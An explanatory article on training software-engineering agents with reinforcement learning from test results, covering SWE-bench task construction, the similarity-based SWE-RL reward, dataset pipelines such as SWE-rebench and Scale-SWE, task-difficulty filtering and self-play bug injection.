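# Reinforcement Learning from Execution Feedback for Software-Engineering Agents: Results, Cost and Generalisation

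## What does it mean to train a coding agent by running its code?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a software repository over many turns by calling tools such as a shell and a file editor. A repository is the folder that holds a project's source files, tests and change history. One way to train such an agent is to have it attempt real programming tasks, run the project's own tests on the code it produces, and adjust the model's weights to make the behaviour that led to passing attempts more likely. This is reinforcement learning from execution feedback, where execution feedback means any information that comes from running code. People often call this approach "SWE-RL" (SWE is short for software engineering), but the name comes from a method Meta published in February 2025 that ran no tests during training. That method scored a patch by how closely its text resembled the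 developers' patch.

Programming suits reinforcement learning because tests can grade code without a human judge. The grade is only as reliable as the task, so the example below goes through one task in detail. It is invented and much smaller than most real tasks.

### One bug, from report to grade

A Python project for online catalogues has a function that calculates how many pages a list of search results needs. The function uses a double slash (`//`), which divides and rounds down.

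```python
def page_count(total, per_page):
    return total // per_page + 1
```

A user opens an issue, or ticket, on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. The user complains that a search with 20 results, at 10 per page, shows three pages and the last one is empty. The user has never heard of `page_count` and doesn't mention it.

A developer repairs the function and proposes the change as a pull request, together with some tests. Whoever turns this into a task splits the pull request in two. The changes to the code become the gold patch, the reference solution, and the changes to the test files become the test patch. Then they roll the repository back to the commit just before the fix, run the tests once without the gold patch and once with it, and sort them by what happened:

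```python
def test_exact_multiple():       # fail-to-pass
    assert page_count(20, 10) == 2

def test_partial_last_page():    # pass-to-pass
    assert page_count(21, 10) == 3

def test_no_results():           # pass-to-pass
    assert page_count(0, 10) == 1
```

The first test fails on the old code and passes on the new, so it checks the repair. The other two pass on both versions, so they check that the repair broke nothing. `test_partial_last_page` had been in the repository for years. The developer wrote `test_no_results` along with the fix, but it is still pass-to-pass because the old code also passes it.

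This format comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which requires at least one fail-to-pass test per task. It excludes tasks whose tests call a function that only the gold patch introduces, because even a human developer could hardly guess the function's name.

The agent starts in a sandbox, an isolated container with the old version of the repository and everything the code needs to run. The harness is an ordinary program that gives the model its prompt and tools, runs its commands and returns their output. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness in which each turn must contain some reasoning and exactly one command, and two commands in one turn produce an error. A session on the page bug might go as follows.

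1. The agent searches the code for the word "page" and finds `page_count` among a few dozen hits.
2. It opens the file and reads the function.
3. It writes a throwaway script that prints `page_count(20, 10)`. The output is 3, which reproduces the bug.
4. It changes the return line to `-(-total // per_page)`, a Python idiom for division that rounds up. The script now prints 2.
5. It runs the existing tests, and `test_partial_last_page` passes.
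6. It tries a search with no results, gets 0, and finds that the web page would then read "Page 1 of 0". It changes the line to `max(1, -(-total // per_page))`.
7. It deletes the script and calls `submit`, which ends the session and hands over the changed lines as a patch.

The grader applies the patch, runs the chosen tests and counts the task as resolved only if every one of them passes. Step 6 therefore matters a good deal:

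| What `page_count` returns | 20 results | 21 results | 0 results | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total // per_page + 1` (old code) | 3, fail | 3, pass | 1, pass | 0 |
| `total // per_page` | 2, pass | 2, fail | 0, fail | 0 |
| `-(-total // per_page)` | 2, pass | 3, pass | 0, fail | 0 |
| `max(1, -(-total // per_page))` | 2, pass | 3, pass | 1, pass | 1 |

An agent that stopped after step 5 would have fixed everything the user complained about but still scored 0, the same as an agent that changed nothing.

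Real tasks can be nearly this small. Golubev and colleagues print the full record of one from DeepChem, a Python library for machine learning in chemistry. After a program replaces part of a dataset, a function still reports the old size of 10 rows when there are now 9. The developers' fix adds one line. The record lists one fail-to-pass test and no pass-to-pass tests, so a patch that corrected the size but broke another part of the library would still pass. SWE-bench tasks usually test more of the existing behaviour. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 extra tests for this purpose.

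### Output to read and results to score

Code ran for two quite different purposes in that story, and the phrase "execution feedback" covers both.

While the agent works, the 3, the 2 and the test log from step 5 become text in the model's input. They affect which command it writes next but don't change its weights. After the agent submits, the grader runs the hidden tests and turns the result into a number, which the training procedure uses to change the weights. The agent never reads the log from the hidden tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the agent receives the issue text and the code but not the tests that decide its score. The repository may still contain older tests, and the prompt that Golubev and colleagues use allows the agent to run them but forbids it to edit them.

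Running code can produce output for the agent to read or a reward for training, and either use can occur without the other. An agent trained only by copying examples still reads command output when it works. On a real project there is usually no hidden test, so the agent only has the output to read. In training, an agent whose own script prints "all good" gets no reward unless the hidden tests pass.

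The scoring rule can be simple. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), an agent with 32 billion parameters, has four tools (a shell, a search, a file editor and a command to finish). Its reward is 1 if the patch passes a selected sample of the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests within five minutes, and 0 if any test fails or time runs out. The official SWE-bench evaluation allows thirty minutes, but the developers accepted a shorter limit to speed up training. A correct patch with slow tests can therefore score 0 in training and still pass the evaluation. A wrong patch can also score 1 if the sample leaves out the tests it would fail.

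### The session as a learning problem

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for all this. At turn $t$ the sandbox is in some complete state: every file, every running process. The agent can't see that state. What it has is a history, $h_t$, which opens with the issue text and then alternates between the agent's own actions (each one a command, with the reasoning before it) and the outputs that came back, up to the most recent output. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, writes action $a_t$ after that history. Language models write one token, or word fragment, at a time, so the probability of a whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

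$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) = \prod_k \pi_\theta(a_{t,k} \mid h_t, a_{t,<k}).$$

A trajectory, $\tau$, is the complete record of a session. Its outcome reward $R(\tau)$ is 1 if the final patch passes the tests and 0 if not, and the agent receives no reward before the end. Training adjusts the agent's weights to maximize the expected value of $R(\tau)$.

The policy samples its actions, so ten attempts at the page bug give ten different trajectories. Suppose three submit the fix with `max(1, ...)` and seven submit the version that only rounds up. The average reward is 0.3, which is also the estimate of pass@1 for the task, the chance that one attempt solves it. Averaging over all tasks gives the pass@1 that benchmark tables report. With a 0/1 reward, training therefore directly optimises the metric later used to judge the agent, at least on the training tasks. Pass@10 counts a task as solved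 if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The page bug would score 100% on pass@10 but 30% on pass@1, so readers need to know which metric a claim uses. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) criticise the field's practice of reporting pass@N as pass@1 and warn against publishing only the best of several runs.

A one-shot programming puzzle fits the same formulas but doesn't use most of their structure. The model reads the whole problem, writes one program and gets one score. Golubev and colleagues call this a degenerate case because the environment returns nothing before that score.

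Repository work is harder partly because the agent can look at only a small part of the code and has to choose which part. The average SWE-bench codebase has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, excluding tests, and the average gold patch changes 33 lines. In the page example, nothing in `page_count` shows that another file prints "Page 1 of 0", so the agent can discover this only by opening that file or trying an empty search.

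The turns also depend on each other. A command can change the sandbox, and every later command runs in the changed version. If the agent makes a second, careless edit in turn 4, the test log in turn 5 will show errors unrelated to the user's bug, and the agent may spend the next ten turns chasing them. Sessions are long enough for this to happen. Golubev and colleagues cap theirs at 40 turns in the first stage of training and 80 in the second, with up to 131,000 tokens of history.

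The score also comes only at the end of an attempt. In the attempts that stop after step 5, the search and the script were fine and the first edit was mostly correct, but every step receives the same score of 0. That score doesn't identify the missing check for an empty search as the error, so the training procedure has to find it by comparing many attempts.

### Copying good sessions or scoring one's own

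The main alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples by adjusting its weights to make a target text more probable for a given input. Jimenez and colleagues trained an early specialist model, SWE-Llama, this way on pairs of issues and pull requests. They collected about 19,000 pairs and trained on about 10,000, excluding those with very long texts. The input was the issue with the relevant files, and the target was the gold patch. No code ran during training, and the pull requests didn't need to contain tests. In later projects, the student model imitates whole trajectories from a stronger model, so that it also learns how to search and test.

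For the page bug, imitation would train the model on a session that ends in `max(1, ...)` and make such sessions more likely. This model keeps making the mistake of only rounding up, but the examples don't include that version, so imitation doesn't directly discourage it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts. Seven contain the mistake and score 0, three avoid it and score 1, and the weight update favours the three (a later section explains how). As the model's mistakes change during training, new attempts expose them. Reinforcement learning also doesn't need a stronger model to copy from.

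Imitation does have an advantage, though, because the model learns from every token of a good example, whereas a reinforcement learning session of 80 turns yields a single reward. If all ten attempts at a task fail, comparing them doesn't show what success would look like, but one worked example does.

A common compromise is to use execution to choose what the model imitates. Golubev and colleagues first ran their starting model ten times on each training task, kept the 6,548 trajectories whose patches passed the tests, and fine-tuned the model on those, skipping the turns with wrongly formatted commands. They call this rejection fine-tuning. It is still imitation, since the model learns only from successful attempts, whereas reinforcement learning would also have used the failed ones to discourage the behaviour that produced them. They added this step because the starting model so often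 wrote commands the harness couldn't parse that it needed to learn the format before reinforcement learning could help much. Together AI skipped such a warm-up and trained DeepSWE with reinforcement learning alone.

### What the benchmarks contain

Three collections of tasks come up constantly in this field, and all of them follow the format of the page bug.

The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python repositories, filtered from about 90,000 pull requests. Many of the tasks were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests required unstated details. OpenAI therefore had 93 developers screen 1,699 of them, with three developers reviewing each task, and removed any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. They are all in Python and mostly small. The annotators judged that 196 would take an experienced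 developer under fifteen minutes and only 45 would take over an hour.

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out that 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Their benchmark requires more code. It excludes edits of up to ten lines, such as the fix for the page bug, and its reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across 4.1 files. The first release had 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories: 731 public tasks, 858 kept private to check for overfitting, and 276 from startups' private code. The public tasks cover Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Each task comes with a rewritten problem statement, a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the names of the functions and classes to create, so the agent has less to guess than in Verified.

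A score on SWE-Bench Pro now needs a version number because the benchmark has changed. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) describes a revision that rewrote parts of many problem statements, tests and environments and removed some tasks, including 9 of the 80 older tasks it checked. *ContextWeaver* (2026) counts 642 public tasks, down from 731. OpenAI has moved away from both SWE-bench Verified, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and SWE-Bench Pro, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, for reasons that affect how far any of these scores generalise to other work.

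SWE-rebench is the name of both a training set and a test. The training set of Badertdinov and colleagues holds 21,336 Python tasks from 3,468 repositories, which an automated pipeline collected without manual checking. Golubev and colleagues drew their training tasks from it. A successor, *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), adds 32,079 tasks in 20 languages. The test is a leaderboard with new tasks every month, built from issues newer than the models' training data so that a model can't have read the answer beforehand. It started with 294 tasks, and *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 by June 2026.

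## What did the original SWE-RL do, and why did later work run the tests?

Researchers rewarded models for passing tests before SWE-RL, but the early work used small, self-contained problems. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained Meta's Llama models on problems from programming contests. The model gets up to three tries at each problem. After each try, a program runs the code on a few public tests and, if any fail, adds the errors to the conversation. Once the public tests pass or the tries run out, the program also runs a larger set of private tests. The reward is 1 if the code passes every test and -1 if it fails any. A reply without valid code gets a penalty of 0.2.

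Training raised the share of test problems that the 70-billion-parameter model solved from 27.5% to 40.1%. Before training, the model hardly used the error messages. It often returned the same program unchanged, and three tries with feedback solved only about one percentage point more than three independent tries without it. After training, the difference was ten points. When Gehring and colleagues substituted errors from a solution to an unrelated problem, far fewer repairs succeeded, so the trained model was using the messages.

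A contest program is one short file that runs almost anywhere, but a repository needs its own dependencies, and its tests can take minutes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduced a prominent reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, reports that long evaluation times kept its developers from applying the method extensively to software engineering. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) also cites the resources that execution takes, and adds that few real projects come with an environment in which their code will run. Three of the team had worked on RLEF and knew how to reward passing tests, but the team chose not to run any repository code during training.

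### Learning from merged pull requests

Wei and colleagues collected GitHub's public events from January 2015 to August 2024 and cloned 4.6 million repositories, excluding those that SWE-bench uses. This gave them 24 million merged pull requests. They removed those that bots had made and those that were empty, very large or only updated versions, which left about 11 million.

In early trials, SWE-RL gave the model only the files that the developers had changed, and the model learned to edit every file it was given. SWE-RL therefore used another Llama model to identify some related files that the developers had left unchanged, and included those too.

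Reinforcement learning used a smaller selection of about 273,000 pull requests. Each had to link to an issue that reported a bug, and its patch had to change program code. The model receives one prompt with the issue and the full contents of the files. It reasons in writing and then gives its edits, each of which consists of a passage to find and the text to put in its place. That is the whole attempt: the model has no shell and gets no second turn. A program converts the edits into a patch $p$ and compares it with the gold patch $p^*$:

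$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is wrong,} \\ \operatorname{sim}(p, p^*) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The similarity comes from `SequenceMatcher`, a tool in *difflib*, the part of Python's standard library that compares sequences. It finds the longest stretch of text that the two patches share, then looks for more shared stretches on either side of it, and so on. If these stretches add up to $M$ characters, and the two patches together have $T$ characters, then

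$$\operatorname{sim}(p, p^*) = \frac{2M}{T}.$$

Identical patches score 1, and patches with nothing in common score 0.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct this way for 1,600 steps. Each step sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 issues and updated the weights once. That makes 819,200 attempts at no more than 51,200 different issues. The run used 512 Nvidia H100 GPUs for about 32 hours.

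### How much of the gain was formatting?

The simplest evaluation gives the model the files that need changing, allows it one patch, and runs the SWE-bench Verified tests on the result. It measures only repair, because the model doesn't have to search the repository.

| Model | Answers in the right format | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, before training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Same model after supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
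| Same model after SWE-RL | 95.6% | 34.8% |

About 93% of the original model's failures in the first row were badly formatted answers. It produced usable answers to 61 of the 500 issues, and 27 of those (44%) were correct, compared with 36% of the SWE-RL model's usable answers. This doesn't show that the original model was better at fixing bugs, because it may have got the format right mostly on easy issues. Still, the jump from 5.4% to 34.8% is weak evidence that the model became much better at fixing them.

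The supervised model is a fairer comparison. It started from the same Llama model, and its code-editing examples came from the same selection of pull requests. It got the format right slightly more often than the SWE-RL model but solved 26 fewer issues, a difference of 5.2 percentage points.

Wei and colleagues also repeated the training with a stricter reward, which gave 1 for an exact match with the gold patch and 0 for any other well-formed patch. The resulting model solved 29.0%, with 94.2% of its answers in the right format. Exact matches were so rare that the average reward was still close to zero when training ended, so most of the training signal came from the penalty for bad formatting. Yet this run achieved most of SWE-RL's gain from 5.4% to 34.8%. Learning to write usable edits probably explains most of that gain, and partial credit for similar patches explains roughly the last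 six points.

### Five hundred patches per issue

SWE-RL's best-known result, 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified, involved running many tests. It comes from a fixed sequence of steps called Agentless Mini. The model first looks at the names of the files in the repository and picks the ones that probably need changes. It then writes 500 candidate patches for each issue, along with tests meant to reproduce the bug. Agentless Mini runs the patches against up to 30 of these tests and against existing tests from the project, ranks the patches, and submits the top one. SWE-bench's own hidden tests are used only to grade that patch.

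Wei and colleagues report the result as pass@1 because they submit one patch per issue, although Agentless Mini picked that patch from 500 candidates. SWE-RL's score rose from 33.6% with 20 candidates to 40.0% with 160, and the remaining 340 added one point. The supervised model scored 36.2% with all 500 candidates, so the advantage of reinforcement learning was still about five points.

### A correct patch that scores badly

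The page-counting bug from the previous section illustrates a weakness of similarity. The gold patch changed the last line of the function to `return max(1, -(-total // per_page))`. For the four other attempts below, the similarity compares only the new `return` line with the developer's, to keep the arithmetic short.

| New `return` line | Similarity | Result of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| `return max(0, -(-total // per_page))` | 0.97 | fail |
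| `return -(-total // per_page)` | 0.88 | fail |
| `return total // per_page` | 0.80 | fail |
| `return (total - 1) // per_page + 1 if total else 1` | 0.58 | pass |

The first attempt shares 35 of its 36 characters with the gold line, so it scores 70/72. Its one wrong character brings back "Page 1 of 0" for an empty search. The last attempt passes all three tests, but it shares only 25 characters with the gold line. The two lines have 86 characters in total, so it scores 50/86.

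A full patch also contains the deleted line and some surrounding code, which would be the same in all four attempts. This shared text would raise every score and narrow the gaps, but it wouldn't change the order. The order matters because SWE-RL learns from how each attempt compares with the others on the same issue. If these four were the whole group, the update would make the only correct answer less likely.

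On average, patches that look more like the developers' must also work more often, or the graded reward would not have beaten exact matching. But the example shows a problem that more data wouldn't remove. When a bug has several good repairs, whichever one the developers wrote gets the highest reward, and a near copy that fails because of one small mistake can score higher than an original solution that works.

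### Why similarity still has defenders

The main argument for a similarity reward is that it scales to more training tasks, because it needs only the developers' patch and no container or tests. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of NVIDIA models, uses a similarity reward in its software-engineering stage. It argues that having to run large numbers of Docker containers (the usual form of sandbox) had limited earlier projects to around 10,000 training tasks.

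They also tried to make the comparison less literal. Their version shows both patches to a second language model, Kimi-Dev-72B, and asks whether they are equivalent. The probability that it assigns to "yes" becomes the reward. In a trial with a 14-billion-parameter model, which had to work from four files chosen by a search step, the results on SWE-bench Verified were:

| Reward | Issues solved, average of four runs |
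|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 38.8% |
| Text similarity | 41.2% |
| Text similarity, with scores below 0.5 set to 0 | 41.6% |
| Second model's judgement | 42.3% |

The developers conclude that text similarity scores below 0.5 are unreliable. A cut-off at 0.5 would not help with the page bug, since all four attempts score above it. The choice of reward also made little difference to the results. When the model received exactly the files that needed editing, all the trained versions scored between 42.6% and 43.0%, compared with 41.7% before training.

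The finished 14-billion-parameter model solved 43.1%, slightly more than the 42.2% of DeepSWE, which is more than twice its size and learned from test results. A model trained with an execution-free reward can therefore be competitive, but it is hard to credit the reward for this result. *Nemotron-Cascade* had already reached 39.6% through other training before the software-engineering stage began, and it repairs code in a fixed sequence of steps, whereas DeepSWE works as an agent. Neither NVIDIA's team nor Wei and colleagues trained the same model on the same issues with a test-based reward, so we don't know how much performance is lost by rewarding similarity instead of passing tests.

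Most later work on coding agents uses tests anyway. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the rewards in this field, calls execution the most faithful reward for fixing issues because what matters is whether the patch works. It recommends test results as the main reward wherever a repository has usable tests, with similarity in a supporting role. Using tests also takes less extra work for a coding agent than it would have for SWE-RL, which could avoid sandboxes because its model never ran a command. An agent needs a sandbox from the start, so the similarity reward no longer saves the work of building one, though running the tests still takes time.

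Wei and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. Their reward compares text rather than meaning, which they note may discourage the model from exploring different repairs that work equally well. They also criticise Agentless Mini for choosing files by their names and locations in the repository without reading the contents, and for splitting the work into separate steps, which prevents the model from learning from the results of its own actions or considering the problem as a whole. Getting the best results also takes many samples.

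The original SWE-RL team planned to have the model work as an agent that finds and repairs bugs by itself, to add execution so that it could interact with the repository, and to use fewer samples. Wei and several colleagues followed up with a self-play version of SWE-RL that runs tests. Any method that runs tests needs thousands of runnable repositories, which the original SWE-RL did not need.

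## Where do runnable repositories, bugs and tests come from?

Very few past code changes can become training tasks. *SWE-rebench V2* started with 29.5 million GitHub pull requests and ended with 32,079 tasks, about one in 920. Most of the others lacked tests, a linked issue or a sandbox in which the old code would run. Some projects therefore use language models to write the missing tests and issues, and others break working code on purpose.

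### Rebuilding an old version of a project

If the developer fixed the page-counting bug in 2019, turning that fix into a task requires the commit just before it and a container that can still run the 2019 code. The container needs the right versions of Python and every library the project uses, because a newer version of a library may lack a function that the old code calls. Some projects also need system software that their installation files don't mention.

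The SWE-rebench V2 pipeline uses a coding agent to set up each repository. The agent reads the project's files, tries to install everything, reads the errors and tries again until the tests run. It does this once per repository, and the pipeline reuses the resulting commands for every task from that repository. For languages such as C++, the commands must also rebuild the program after each patch, because otherwise the tests would run on the old program and a correct patch would appear to have no effect. Another language model writes a parser that turns the test log into a list of passes and failures.

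The pipeline then runs the whole test suite with and without the gold patch, and keeps a task only if it has at least one fail-to-pass test. Three language models judge whether the issue gives enough information to write a fix, and the pipeline drops the task unless all three agree that it does. Finally, the pipeline repeats the test runs three times and drops any task whose results change, because an unstable test would sometimes give a correct patch a reward of 0.

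| What the pipeline requires | Pull requests left | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| The change includes tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| It also has a link to an issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| The repository has enough stars and closed issues | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| The sandbox works and a test goes from fail to pass | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| The issue is clear | 33,049 | 3,701 |
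| Three runs give the same results | 32,079 | 3,617 |

Only 7% of the changes that the pipeline tried to run got through the step in the fifth row. The main obstacle was installation, which succeeded for about 20% of repositories. The agent might choose the wrong compiler version, miss a system library, start in the wrong folder of a large project, or need a password for a private package server. Sometimes it stopped too early, leaving an installation that looked complete but wasn't.

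More attempts would get many of these repositories working. In a trial on 103 tasks with known working installations, the best version of the agent succeeded in 27.1% of single attempts, and it succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 62.7% of the tasks. A fixed sequence of steps that couldn't explore the project scored 12.1% and 15.7% on the same measures. The developers still allowed only one attempt per repository, because using the same computing on more repositories yielded more tasks. The agent's model calls cost about $1,900 in total. Building and checking containers for all 583,809 candidates took around 26,400 hours of machine time.

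The check for vague issues is less dependable than the test runs. On issues labelled by OpenAI's annotators, a single model with the chosen prompt caught only about 10% of the vague ones, although 83% of the issues it flagged were vague. Three judges, each able to reject an issue, should catch more, but some vague issues will still get through.

### Filling in missing tests and issues

A pull request without tests or an issue may still contain a useful fix. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Scale-SWE, a system in which three agents supply whatever is missing. Scale-SWE started with 6 million pull requests to Python projects. A language model removed trivial changes, such as corrected comments, leaving about 1 million.

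The first agent builds containers for at most ten pull requests per repository. Each remaining pull request uses the container built for the one closest to it in number, and the system discards it if its tests don't run properly there. The second agent reads the change, writes between two and ten tests, and revises them until they fail on the old code and pass on the new code. The third agent writes an issue from the point of view of a user who has just encountered the bug. It has seen the fix and the tests, so it can name any new function that the tests call, but it is instructed not to reveal the solution. The system produced 100,000 tasks from 5,200 repositories.

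It is difficult to write an issue without revealing the solution. SWE-rebench V2 also provides more than 120,000 tasks with issues that a model wrote from pull requests. In a check of 509 such issues, 23% revealed some detail of the implementation and 2.4% revealed the solution outright. SWE-rebench V2 describes these tasks as less reliable.

Four doctoral students checked 100 Scale-SWE tasks and judged 94 of them valid. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran 21,099 tasks from Scale-SWE, SWE-rebench V2 and R2E-Gym, and 15% failed basic checks. In 1,652 cases, the gold patch failed its own tests. A language model with a shell then rejected more than half of the remaining tasks, mostly because their tests accepted wrong patches or rejected correct ones (covered in a later section). The model's review was more demanding than the students' because the model wrote new patches and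 ran the tests on them. It also rewrote 1,233 issues to mention behaviour that the tests required.

### Breaking code that works

*SWE-smith* (2025) avoids most of the installation work by starting with a repository that already runs. A program or a language model changes some of the code, and the change becomes a task if it makes existing tests fail. For example, removing `max(1, ...)` from the repaired page counter would make `test_no_results` fail. The gold patch reverses the change, and a language model writes the issue. One installation can serve hundreds of tasks. SWE-smith has 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories, about 390 each, whereas SWE-rebench V2 gets about nine from each repository.

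Artificial bugs may not resemble the ones developers make. Zhao and colleagues found that SWE-smith consists largely of logic errors, such as a wrong condition, with few bugs in which two parts of a program use incompatible ways of calling a function or in which old data stays in memory. To address this, *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains its bug-writing model on real fixes in reverse, and reports a more balanced range of bug types. *SWE-Hub* (2026) combines several kinds of task in one system: small artificial bugs, bugs that show up far from their cause, and the construction of whole repositories.

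Two older collections are also common in training. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced 2,438 tasks from 11 repositories, using real issues and containers that people had prepared. It also released 64,689 issues without containers. R2E-Gym starts from individual commits, which need no issue or pull request. It collects or generates the tests, and a language model writes the issue from the commit and the test results. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that R2E-Gym has more than 8,000 tasks, but Zhao and colleagues count 4,600 from 10 repositories. The lower figure may exclude repositories that also appear in SWE-bench, which Together AI also excluded when it selected 4,500 tasks for DeepSWE.

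| Collection | Code change | Issue text | Tasks | Repositories | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Real pull requests | Human | 2,438 | 11 | Python |
| R2E-Gym | Real commits | Model | 4,600 to over 8,000 | 10 for the smaller count | Python |
| SWE-smith | Artificial bugs | Model | 50,000 | 128 | Python |
| SWE-rebench | Real pull requests | Human | 21,336 | 3,468 | Python |
| SWE-rebench V2, main set | Real pull requests | Human | 32,079 | 3,617 | 20 |
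| Scale-SWE | Real pull requests | Model | 100,000 | 5,200 | Python |

Zhao and colleagues compared three of these sources by collecting successful sessions from each with the same stronger model, then training the same 30-billion-parameter model separately on each set to imitate them. It solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified after training on SWE-Gym, 54.6% after SWE-smith and 64.0% after Scale-SWE. They conclude that models learn more from real changes than from artificial ones. SWE-smith's 50,000 artificial tasks gave no better a result than SWE-Gym's 2,438 real ones, which supports this conclusion. But Scale-SWE also covers far more repositories than the other two, so the origin of its bugs may not explain its lead. The experiment also used imitation, whereas tasks for reinforcement learning must meet an extra requirement.

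### Tasks that are always or never solved

While developing DeepSWE, Together AI tried training on SWE-smith and SWE-Gym but saw little improvement. For many tasks, every attempt failed. R2E-Gym worked best, and the developers credit its range of difficulty, which let the agent progress to harder problems. They give no figures for this comparison. The result is evidence that the other two collections were too hard for their 32-billion-parameter model in 2025, but they might still be useful for training a stronger one.

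The usual training methods compare each attempt at a task with the average score of its group, so the model learns nothing from a task when every attempt gets the same score. If all eight attempts score 0, or all eight score 1, each attempt equals the average. When the model solves a task with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, the chance that all eight get the same score is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$.

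| Chance of solving the task | Chance that all eight attempts score the same |
|---|---|
| 5% | 66% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 43% |

Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on R2E-Gym. During the first 127 updates, 35.0% of attempts were in groups where every attempt failed and 16.6% were in groups where every attempt passed, so more than half of the attempts taught the model nothing.

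They therefore retire a task the first time all eight attempts succeed, or after all eight fail on three consecutive appearances. In a similar run with these rules, the share of wasted attempts fell from 49.4% in the first 100 updates to 19.6% in updates 401 to 500. Waiting for three complete failures gives the model some time to become able to solve a hard task. Retiring the unsolved tasks made no clear difference to the score on SWE-bench Verified, so the benefit of that rule is that it wastes less computing.

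Retiring solved tasks can do harm in a long training run. Liu and colleagues later trained the same small model on 7,500 tasks and retired only the ones it had mastered, which came to 44% of the pool by update 350. The model's success rate on a sample of the retired tasks fell from 95% at that point to 85% at update 500. Its score on SWE-bench Verified also fell by 8.6 points in the 200 updates after its peak. The training reward barely changed, because it counted every retired task as solved. A 9-billion-parameter model kept its success rate of 97% on its retired tasks, so the smaller model may have lacked the capacity to retain old skills while learning new ones.

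### Rewriting tasks to suit the model

*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks of the right difficulty during training instead of searching a fixed collection for them. Its pipeline, TaskPilot, takes a real repository and has a language model write an issue, a gold patch and hidden tests. TaskPilot checks that the tests fail before the patch and pass after it. The 4-billion-parameter model in training then attempts the task several times. If the model succeeds too often or too rarely, TaskPilot revises the task and tries again. The target success rate in the first four rounds was 50%.

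One of their examples concerns a Python library called optbinning and a method that finds the narrowest interval containing a given share of the data. The code, gold patch and tests stayed the same while the issue changed:

- A version of 1,883 characters didn't explain whether points at the ends of the interval count or how to measure its width. No attempt succeeded.
- A version of 2,398 characters explained both but didn't indicate where the fault was. Half the attempts succeeded.
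- A version of only 403 characters named the class, the method, an input that fails and the error message. Every attempt succeeded.

The first version was unfairly hard because the model had to guess what the tests required. The last version removed most of the work of finding the bug.

Each round produced about 300 tasks for the current version of the model. Training on the first round's tasks raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 39.4% to 49.1%. When Kim and colleagues instead used 300 real SWE-rebench tasks that the model sometimes solved, it scored 48.0%. The artificial tasks were therefore about as useful as real ones of suitable difficulty, but finding the real ones required many test attempts. After four rounds and about 1,200 artificial tasks, the score was 59.1%, compared with 53.4% after training on 1,500 real tasks selected for the starting model. A fifth round raised the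 score from 59.1% to 61.5%, but only after the team switched to a stronger model for writing tasks and aimed for success rates of 50% or less.

Liu and colleagues' experiment makes the advantage of new tasks less certain. They trained the same starting model on 3,606 unchanged R2E-Gym tasks and reached 62.0%, with about a sixth as many training attempts. The two projects used different harnesses and training settings. TaskPilot clearly helped in Kim and colleagues' own setup, but a well-tuned method matched it with fixed data.

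### One model that injects and repairs bugs

In Wei and colleagues' self-play version of SWE-RL, the model being trained creates its own bugs. The researchers supply containers with repositories and their dependencies, but no issues, list of tests or test command. They use one prompt to have the model inject a bug and another to have it repair one. Both roles share the same weights, and training updates them for both roles together.

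In its first role, the model explores the repository, works out how to run some of the tests, and submits five files that together make up a bug artifact:

| File | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `bug_inject.diff` | Breaks the code |
| `test_weaken.diff` | Removes or loosens tests that would reveal the bug |
| `test_files.txt` | Lists the test files to restore before grading |
| `test_script.sh` | Runs the tests |
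| `test_parser.py` | Converts the output into a list of passes and failures |

For the page counter, the first file might remove `max(1, ...)` and the second might delete `test_no_results`. In its second role, the model receives the code after both changes. Its instructions contain `test_weaken.diff` in reverse instead of a written issue. The reversed diff shows the deleted test that the repair must pass. The system also deletes the repository's history so that the model can't look up the original code.

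Before a bug becomes a task, an automatic procedure checks the artifact:

- The test files exist in the original repository, and the list includes every file that the weakening patch changes.
- The script and parser work, and enough tests pass on the original code.
- The bug changes a minimum number of code files and causes a minimum number of tests to fail.
- Some of the failing tests pass once the weakening patch is in place.
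- Restoring any one of the changed code files makes at least one failing test pass. This excludes changes that have nothing to do with the bug.

The model then makes several attempts at the repair, typically eight. Each attempt earns 1 if all the tests pass and -1 otherwise. The reward for injecting the bug depends on the solve rate $s$, the share of attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{inject}} = 1 - (1+\alpha)s.$$

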